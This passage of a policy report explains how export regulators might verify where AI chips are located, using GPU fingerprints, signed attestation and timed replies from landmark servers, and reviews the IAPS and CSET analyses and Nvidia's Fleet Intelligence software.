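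An owner could record a fixed fingerprint and replay it. The software therefore starts from a seed, a number that determines which threads race and how long they wait first. Each seed gives a different fingerprint on the same chip. Before a chip is sold, someone would record its fingerprints for many seeds. A trusted server would later send one of those seeds, compare the chip's answer with the record and time the reply. It would use each seed only once.

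Tee and Happel tested 24 H200 GPUs through a cloud provider. They ran the software ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the record and two as tests. A test run's closest match in the record came from the same GPU 98.8% of the time. The better match from two test runs was right every time. In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

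The perfect score comes from a small sample, and its 95% confidence interval extends down to 98.5%. An error rate of 1.5% would misidentify 30 chips in a data centre with 2,000. A larger collection is also more likely to contain two chips with similar fingerprints. The test picked the closest match from 24 known GPUs, so it always returned one of the 24. A location check must also be able to reject a chip that isn't in the record, and these accuracy figures don't measure that ability. Tee and Happel say further work must establish whether fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts and changes in temperature.

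Another problem is that each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while light could travel the 2,600 km from Singapore to Shenzhen and back in about 17 milliseconds, 0.6% of that time. If the running time varies by that much, or an owner can make the software run slightly faster, the extra distance might not show up in the timing. Tee and Happel recognise this risk but do not report how much the running time varied.

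Recording enough fingerprints for five years of daily checks would take about 12 hours of measurement per chip, at eight runs per seed as in the experiment. The verifier would then have to guard the records, because anyone who had them could answer for the chip.

The method also fails if someone can simulate a chip well enough to predict its fingerprint in time. Tee and Happel do not claim to have ruled this out. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting functions, so that an adversary who defeats one can't count on the same attack working at the next check. Fingerprinting has one advantage over a key because the fingerprint comes from the units that perform AI calculations, while the key is in a separate security processor.

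*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) fingerprints GPUs by tiny differences in how they round numbers. These differences identify the model but not the individual chip, so they could reveal that a cheaper GPU had replaced an H100, but not that another H100 had. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) identifies individual GPUs by differences in memory timing and combines this with evidence of network location, without any key from the manufacturer.

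### Why position alone is not enough

In 2009, Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved in *Position Based Cryptography* that, without a key or a fingerprint, correct timing from several directions is not enough to verify a device's position against colluding devices. In their model, verifiers at known places question a prover that shares no secret with them. The adversary has devices at several places, but none at the claimed position, and the devices communicate over a hidden channel.

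The simplest case is a straight line with a verifier at each end and the claimed position in between. The adversary has one device on either side of that position. Let α be the time a signal takes to travel from either device to the claimed position. The result follows in three steps:

1. Each device receives the nearer verifier's message α before it would have reached the claimed position.
2. The devices share their messages, which takes 2α. They now have everything an honest prover would have, but α later.
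3. Each device is α closer to its verifier than an honest prover would be, so its reply arrives exactly on time.

Neither verifier can distinguish the two devices from one honest prover. Harder calculations don't help, because the devices only have to do what an honest prover would do. Adding verifiers doesn't help either, since the adversary can add a device for each one. Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues showed in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010) that quantum signals don't solve the problem if the colluding devices share enough entanglement, a quantum link between particles.

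The proof does not rule out locating a chip that holds a secret key. The colluding devices succeed because each can compute the honest answer by itself. If the answer requires a key that exists in only one chip, the devices have to query that chip and wait for its reply. Chandran and colleagues say that their result would not apply if each prover had tamper-proof hardware that nobody could clone.

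*Quantum Tagging for Tags Containing Secret Classical Data* (Kent, 2010) presents a scheme for a device with such a secret. In its simplest form, the device is between two stations. Each station sends a random bit, timed so that both bits reach the device together. The two bits select one of four secret bits, which the device immediately returns to both stations. It never reveals the other three. If an adversary has moved the device, at least one reply will be late unless the adversary guesses a station's bit in advance, and a wrong guess may release the wrong secret bit. The scheme resembles Hancke and Kuhn's pair of registers, except that two stations select the secret bit instead of one. Kent uses quantum communication only to keep supplying new secret bits. Without it, the scheme would work until the stored bits ran out.

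If someone copies a chip's key into devices at several places, the 2009 result applies again. Each verifier may correctly limit the distance to a different device. In practice, a smuggler with a copied key would need only one device, at the approved address, so the result is mainly a reason not to abandon secret keys. Fingerprints depend on a similar assumption, that nobody can reproduce a chip's answers without the chip.

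### Where the chip is and who is using it

A successful check can tempt an official to run together three facts that need different evidence:

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Where is the part that answered? | A short-range or timed exchange with a verifier in a known place |
| Where is the accelerator? | The same exchange, and good reason to believe that only this accelerator could have answered |
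| Who is using the accelerator? | Records of customers and their access |

The chip that answers a location check may not be the one doing the computing, even when nobody has stolen a key. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a server that gives a remote customer two signed statements to check, one from the Intel main processor and one from the Nvidia GPU. A location check that used only the Intel statement would locate the main processor, so a verifier who wants to locate the GPU needs an answer from the GPU itself.

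Neither position identifies the customer, since a company in another country can rent the chip over the internet. The attestation report covers the chip's firmware and settings, not the person who sent the work. Confidential computing helps identify the chip, but it also hides the customer's code and data from the data-centre operator, which can make the chip's use harder to inspect.

Controls on remote customers therefore need a different kind of enforcement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes them as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use computing power over time. This puts more of the burden on companies' compliance systems. A location check could still support those systems by confirming that a cloud company's reported chips are in its data centre.

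### Between one check and the next

A valid answer is not evidence of where the chip will be hours later. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event when a workload starts. That suits a customer about to send data, but an official verifying the chip's location would need to repeat the attestation.

How often a chip needs to be checked depends on how long an absence would be useful to a smuggler. If removing, moving and reinstalling a chip takes 12 hours in each direction, a check at the same time every day would leave no time to use it elsewhere, while a check at the same time every week would leave six days.

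Unpredictable checks make such absences riskier. If checks come at random, independent times and average one a day, there is about a 0.25% chance that no check will occur while a chip is away for six days. If they average one a week, the chance is about 42%.

These figures assume that every missed check counts against the owner. Gu and colleagues point out that confidential computing does not guarantee availability, so whoever controls the server can stop the chip from answering. An honest owner may also miss checks because of a power cut or a broken network link. If the rules allow three days for repairs before anyone investigates, a smuggler can also be out of contact for three days, however frequent the challenges are.

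## Timing replies from servers at known places

Ping-based location verification is distance bounding over the internet. A landmark server, a trusted server at a known place, sends an AI chip a challenge and times the signed reply. The chip doesn't need a radio, and nobody has to guard a reader inside the owner's building. But the result is far less precise than a card reader's. IAPS puts the error between 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the method and where the landmarks are.

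### From a card reader to a landmark server

Either side could start the exchange. If the landmark starts it, only the landmark's clock matters, so an owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random value and records the time.
2. The message travels over the internet to the data centre, where the server that houses the chip passes it on.
3. The chip signs the value with its identity key and returns the signature.
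4. The landmark records when the signature arrives and checks that it is valid.
5. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance. The chip must be within a circle of that radius around the landmark.
6. Other landmarks can repeat the exchange, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

Each part has a counterpart in the card model:

| At the office door | Over the internet |
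|---|---|
| Reader fixed to a wall | Landmark server at a known place |
| Secret key in the card | Identity key in the AI chip |
| Radio link that works only at short range | Time limit on the reply |
| Reading range of a few centimetres | Distance a signal could cover in the time allowed, often hundreds of kilometres |

The verifier chooses where the landmarks are, so it doesn't have to trust the chip owner about their positions. This removes the main objection to putting a reader in the owner's data centre. IAPS expects that ordinary servers would be good enough, preferably in commercial data centres with fast connections. The servers would be kept in locked racks and run only the necessary software.

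A card reader's short radio range lets it exchange messages only with something close to it, but a landmark can reach a chip anywhere on the internet. Routers forward every message between them, even when the chip is honest. The landmark therefore relies on a time limit, because the only evidence of the chip's location is how quickly its answer arrives.

### What a quick reply rules out

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the chip needed no time to sign, the distance-bounding formula would give a maximum distance of 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time at fibre speed, or 150 km at vacuum speed. A chip that replies in 3 milliseconds would therefore be at most 300 km away at fibre speed, or 450 km at vacuum speed.

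To rule out a site 100 km from the landmark, the reply has to arrive within 1 millisecond at fibre speed or 0.67 milliseconds at the vacuum speed. The time allowed grows in proportion to the distance:

| Landmark and site to rule out | Distance | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre and another nearby | 100 m | 0.001 ms | 0.00067 ms |
| Gdańsk and Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.67 ms |
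| Seoul and Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Singapore and Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |

The limits for Singapore are generous if the chip and the landmark are in the same city. Ruling out all of China requires a slightly shorter limit than ruling out Shenzhen, because the province of Hainan is only about 2,000 km from Singapore. The limit would still be 20 milliseconds at fibre speed, or 13 at the speed of light in a vacuum.

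A landmark in Singapore can therefore show that a nearby chip is not in China, without any equipment in China. Ruling out Malaysia, about a kilometre away across the strait, would be much harder. IAPS suggests that many landmarks close together might eventually allow checks on individual data centres. That could work for data centres in different parts of a city, but telling neighbouring buildings apart would require timing to about a microsecond, and network delays can vary by far more than that.

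### Why an honest chip can seem far away

The time a chip spends signing counts as travel time unless the verifier subtracts it. Suppose a chip is 20 km from a landmark, connected by 40 km of cable, so the signal's round trip takes 0.4 milliseconds. If signing takes another 0.4 milliseconds, the total is 0.8 milliseconds, and the chip could be up to 80 km away at fibre speed or 120 km at the vacuum speed. Only the fibre-speed limit rules out a site 100 km away.

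As with payment cards, subtracting a fixed allowance for signing time is safe only if no owner can speed up the signing. Card protocols avoid this problem by doing slow calculations outside the timed exchange, but IAPS does not specify a protocol that does the same for chips.

Routing is a bigger problem. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that passes through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km although the cities are only about 7,500 km apart. Even with no delays along the way, a landmark's distance estimate would be almost 50% too high if calculated using the speed of light in fibre, and more than double the true distance if calculated using its speed in a vacuum.

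Sometimes a round-trip time is too long to narrow down a chip's location. IAPS reports an average of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times farther from Seoul. At fibre speed, a signal could travel 35,600 km each way in 356 milliseconds, far enough to reach anywhere on Earth.

Repeating the exchange can help, because one quick reply is enough to set the limit. But if every reply is slow, the circle may include a forbidden country, and the check fails. IAPS suspects, from what it calls a moderate amount of experimentation, that using the speed of light in a vacuum would often cause this failure, perhaps for more than half of honest chips.

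A late reply therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling. IAPS also discusses chips that would slow down or stop working if nobody could verify their location. With so many false alarms, this measure could disable equipment that customers had bought and used legally.

There may be fewer separate problems than the failure rate suggests, because the chips in a data centre usually share its connection to the outside world and so will tend to pass or fail together. One extra landmark, or a better connection to an existing one, could let thousands of chips pass at once.

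### The Tokyo and Shanghai example

Researchers used timing to test location claims before anyone proposed it for AI chips. AbdelRahman Abdou of Carleton University and colleagues developed a method for checking whether an internet user's device was in the claimed region. They surrounded the claimed place with three servers and tested whether the delays were consistent with a device inside the triangle. They later developed a related method for checking the location of a website's server.

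Much of the other early work was about cloud companies that might break a contract by moving customers' data to a cheaper country. IAPS notes that such a company has much less reason to cheat than a chip smuggler. The older research still shows what timing can achieve under good conditions. The IAPS report cites a median error of less than 10 km with excellent landmark coverage. An unsigned briefing with the same title, which drew on interviews with Abdou and six other professors, cites less than 100 km. Half the errors are larger than the median, so neither figure is a safe limit for a particular chip.

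In their 2024 IAPS report, Brass and Aarne illustrated the method for AI chips with published measurements of internet delays between cities. In their example, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The company either installs the chip in Tokyo or resells it to a restricted Chinese company, which installs it in Shanghai.

| | Chip in Tokyo | Chip in Shanghai |
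|---|---|---|
| One-way time to Osaka | 4.665 ms | 24.24 ms |
| Equivalent round trip | 9.33 ms | 48.48 ms |
| Maximum distance at fibre speed | 933 km | 4,848 km |
| Conclusion | Chip is not in China | Chip could be in China |

Brass and Aarne conclude that a regulator could accept the first chip's location and should investigate the second chip. The first circle includes part of North Korea, but they think a chip there would be extremely unlikely to reach Osaka in under 5 milliseconds.

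The first result has very little room for error. The nearest corner of China, where it meets Russia and North Korea, is only about 960 km from Osaka. If signing added half a millisecond to the round trip, the circle's radius would grow by 50 km, enough to include that corner. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the radius would be about 1,400 km, enough to include Shanghai. A landmark in Tokyo would largely solve this problem, and Brass and Aarne left one out only for the sake of the example.

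The second result doesn't show that the chip is in China. The circle of 4,848 km also includes Tokyo, Seoul and Bangkok, and a chip in any of them could produce the same delay over a poor connection. The study is best read as an early demonstration of the arithmetic, because it used average delays between data centres and did not test any AI chips.

### Whether a relay would show up

Suppose an owner has declared that an H100 is in Singapore, close to a landmark server, but has moved it to Shenzhen and left a decoy in Singapore to relay the challenges. The round trip between the two cities adds about 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum, and at least 26 in fibre.

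If the landmark allows only 3 milliseconds to answer, a relayed reply arrives far too late. Putting the decoy next to the landmark doesn't help, because the delay comes from the distance to the key. The decoy also can't get the chip's reply in advance, because the random value is too long to guess. Timing therefore solves the relay problem here, as long as the key stays in the chip.

Landmarks have an advantage over payment terminals because the relay has much farther to go. Mastercard's protocol can't reliably detect a relay that adds 1 millisecond, since the response times of genuine cards vary by more than that. Several milliseconds of variation would hardly matter for a relay from Singapore to Shenzhen, which adds far more delay. But a relay from Gdańsk to Kaliningrad adds as little as 0.67 milliseconds, which ordinary variation in internet delays could easily hide.

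How safe the check is also depends on the speed that the verifier assumes. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the landmark in the Japanese example could use any of three limits to rule it out:

| Basis for the limit | Maximum round trip | Result for the honest Tokyo chip (9.3 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Light in a vacuum | 9.1 ms | Fails narrowly |
| Light in fibre | 13.6 ms | Passes |
| Delay measured over the ordinary internet | 48.5 ms | Passes easily |

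The limit based on ordinary internet delays is the least secure because it uses an average delay, not the minimum possible. Under this limit, a reply after 30 milliseconds would count as evidence that the chip was not in Shanghai, although light in fibre could make the round trip in less than half that time. The vacuum limit avoids this weakness, but it rejects the honest chip in Tokyo.

Fibre speed, which Brass and Aarne use in their example, is a compromise that assumes no faster route covers most of the distance. If faster routes became a serious concern, they would switch to the speed of light in a vacuum, but many more honest chips would then fail the check.

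IAPS warns that a well-resourced adversary could distort the measurements by slowing or speeding up messages or by taking control of landmarks, and it does not expect timing to be reliable against such adversaries in every case. It still favours the method, comparing it to a spam filter that stops most spam but misses the most sophisticated messages. The comparison is fair if the goal is to find smugglers who want to stay hidden, because one implausible result could expose them. It is less reassuring for a treaty, where a single undetected cluster of chips might matter a great deal.

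### How many landmarks, and what they would cost

The distance to the nearest forbidden country determines how close a landmark has to be. A chip in Brazil is so far from China and Russia that a slow reply can still rule both out, while a chip in eastern Poland needs a landmark nearby. IAPS would put several landmarks in each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and western Europe. In East Asia, eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia, it would use one for each major city or small region. It estimates that several dozen landmarks would be enough worldwide.

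Landmarks inside China would make the results more precise, but Chinese agents could get physical access to them. They also aren't needed to show that a chip is outside China, since a landmark near the chip's approved address can do that.

IAPS roughly estimates that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Three dozen would then cost at most about $108,000 to set up and $234,000 a year to run, which is consistent with its estimate of less than $1 million for the whole system over several years.

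Avellar and Grunewald published much higher figures in September 2026. They put the chips' new firmware at under $1 million and the network of landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They credit Brass and Aarne for both figures, although the 2024 report gives the much lower total. At that report's highest running cost, $2.5 million a year would pay for about 385 landmarks. The newer range therefore implies a much denser network, more expensive servers or costs that the earlier estimate left out.

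Both estimates are small for this industry. The higher one, $12.5 million, is 0.5% of the $2.5 billion that one company allegedly spent on servers in the Super Micro case. But neither includes the cost of investigating chips that fail the timing check, which could exceed the cost of the timing servers if many chips fail despite being where their owners say they are.

Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers run the landmarks, while BIS would periodically ask exporters or owners to start a check. This is practical because manufacturers know their chips' keys and firmware, but officials would depend on measurements from the company that sold the chips. That company has less reason to cheat than a smuggler does, though it still has a commercial interest in finding few problems with its customers. BIS could reduce this dependence by running some landmarks itself or having an independent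 auditor check the results.

### How CSET compared timing with inspections

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 CSET report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, found that only physical inspections and ping-based checks are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In an interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise said the team had rejected mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory-management tools, GPS and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

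All of these fell short on security, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, which for now means inspections or timing.

Avellar and Grunewald also rate both methods highly. They give a high rating to random requests that owners send in chips for inspection, while CSET finds mail-in inspections insufficiently secure. The safeguards in Avellar and Grunewald's version may explain part of the difference.

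CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each of its two preferred methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than the other method. This is strong evidence that the result doesn't depend on one convenient set of assumptions.

The simulation results are weaker evidence about how well timing would work in practice. Each scenario combines assumptions rather than testing real chips, so running more scenarios cannot show how often a capable smuggler would defeat the check. The results also concern the average return on spending, and an expensive inspection might still be the only way to catch a chip that passes every timed check because someone has copied its key.

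Because ping-based checks have limitations, Feldgoise recommends supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results. Summarizing its cost comparison, CSET concludes that the most effective approach would probably combine a ping-based system with small numbers of physical inspections. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest using timing for continuous, first-line detection, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

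Timing can cover thousands of chips every day but can't identify the building they are in, so it makes sense to leave that to inspectors, who can't visit every day. BIS could also use the timing results to choose which of the many possible sites its few inspectors should visit.

### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's software

Existing chips can take part in timing exchanges. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the method has already worked on Nvidia's H100. Dorsey (2026), in the Heritage Foundation commentary *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, cites the same demonstration in support of the Chip Security Act. The demonstration does not establish how many chips in a worldwide network would fail the check despite being where their owners say they are, or how the system would perform against an owner trying to defeat it.

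Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It shows operators the temperature, power use and faults of their chips across several data centres, and can also show their location. The software was optional at first. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reported that operators had to sign up, and that Nvidia assured customers its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors.

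According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia is developing location verification software that measures communication delays between chips and Nvidia's own servers, reportedly starting with Blackwell. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country chips were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

Nvidia now requires some cloud companies to use the software. The requirement, announced on 30 November 2026, applies to "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described an earlier step, in which cloud companies in the region reportedly had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Nvidia says customers can use the software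 to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that the tool is free.

At the time of the announcement, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The estimated number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is more than four times as large, and few smugglers are likely to have volunteered for monitoring. The new requirement should reach some less willing companies, though perhaps not a buyer that gets its servers from a reseller and falsely claims to be the end user. Nvidia says it will also keep checking customers' sites after shipment.

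Public descriptions of how Fleet Intelligence determines location are less clear. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* says the service uses communication delays and data from the servers. Nvidia's technical introduction to the service describes a small program, or agent, that runs on the computer housing the GPUs and sends data about them to Nvidia. Operators can view their machines grouped by the physical or cloud location where they were enrolled. The introduction does not mention timed challenges or landmark servers.

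The operator controls the computer that runs the agent, so a location the operator enters when enrolling a machine is an unverified claim. A timed reply signed by the GPU itself would be independent evidence, but only if the landmark's position were accurate and the time limit sound.

Fleet Intelligence runs attestation daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. It can monitor an H100 but doesn't offer attestation for it, even though the H100 can produce signed reports and was the chip in the prototype.

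Nvidia's technical introduction also gives no error rate, landmark positions or time limit. If Fleet Intelligence reported that a GPU was in Malaysia, an official would need at least the landmark's position and the measured round-trip time to work out whether the GPU could be in China instead.
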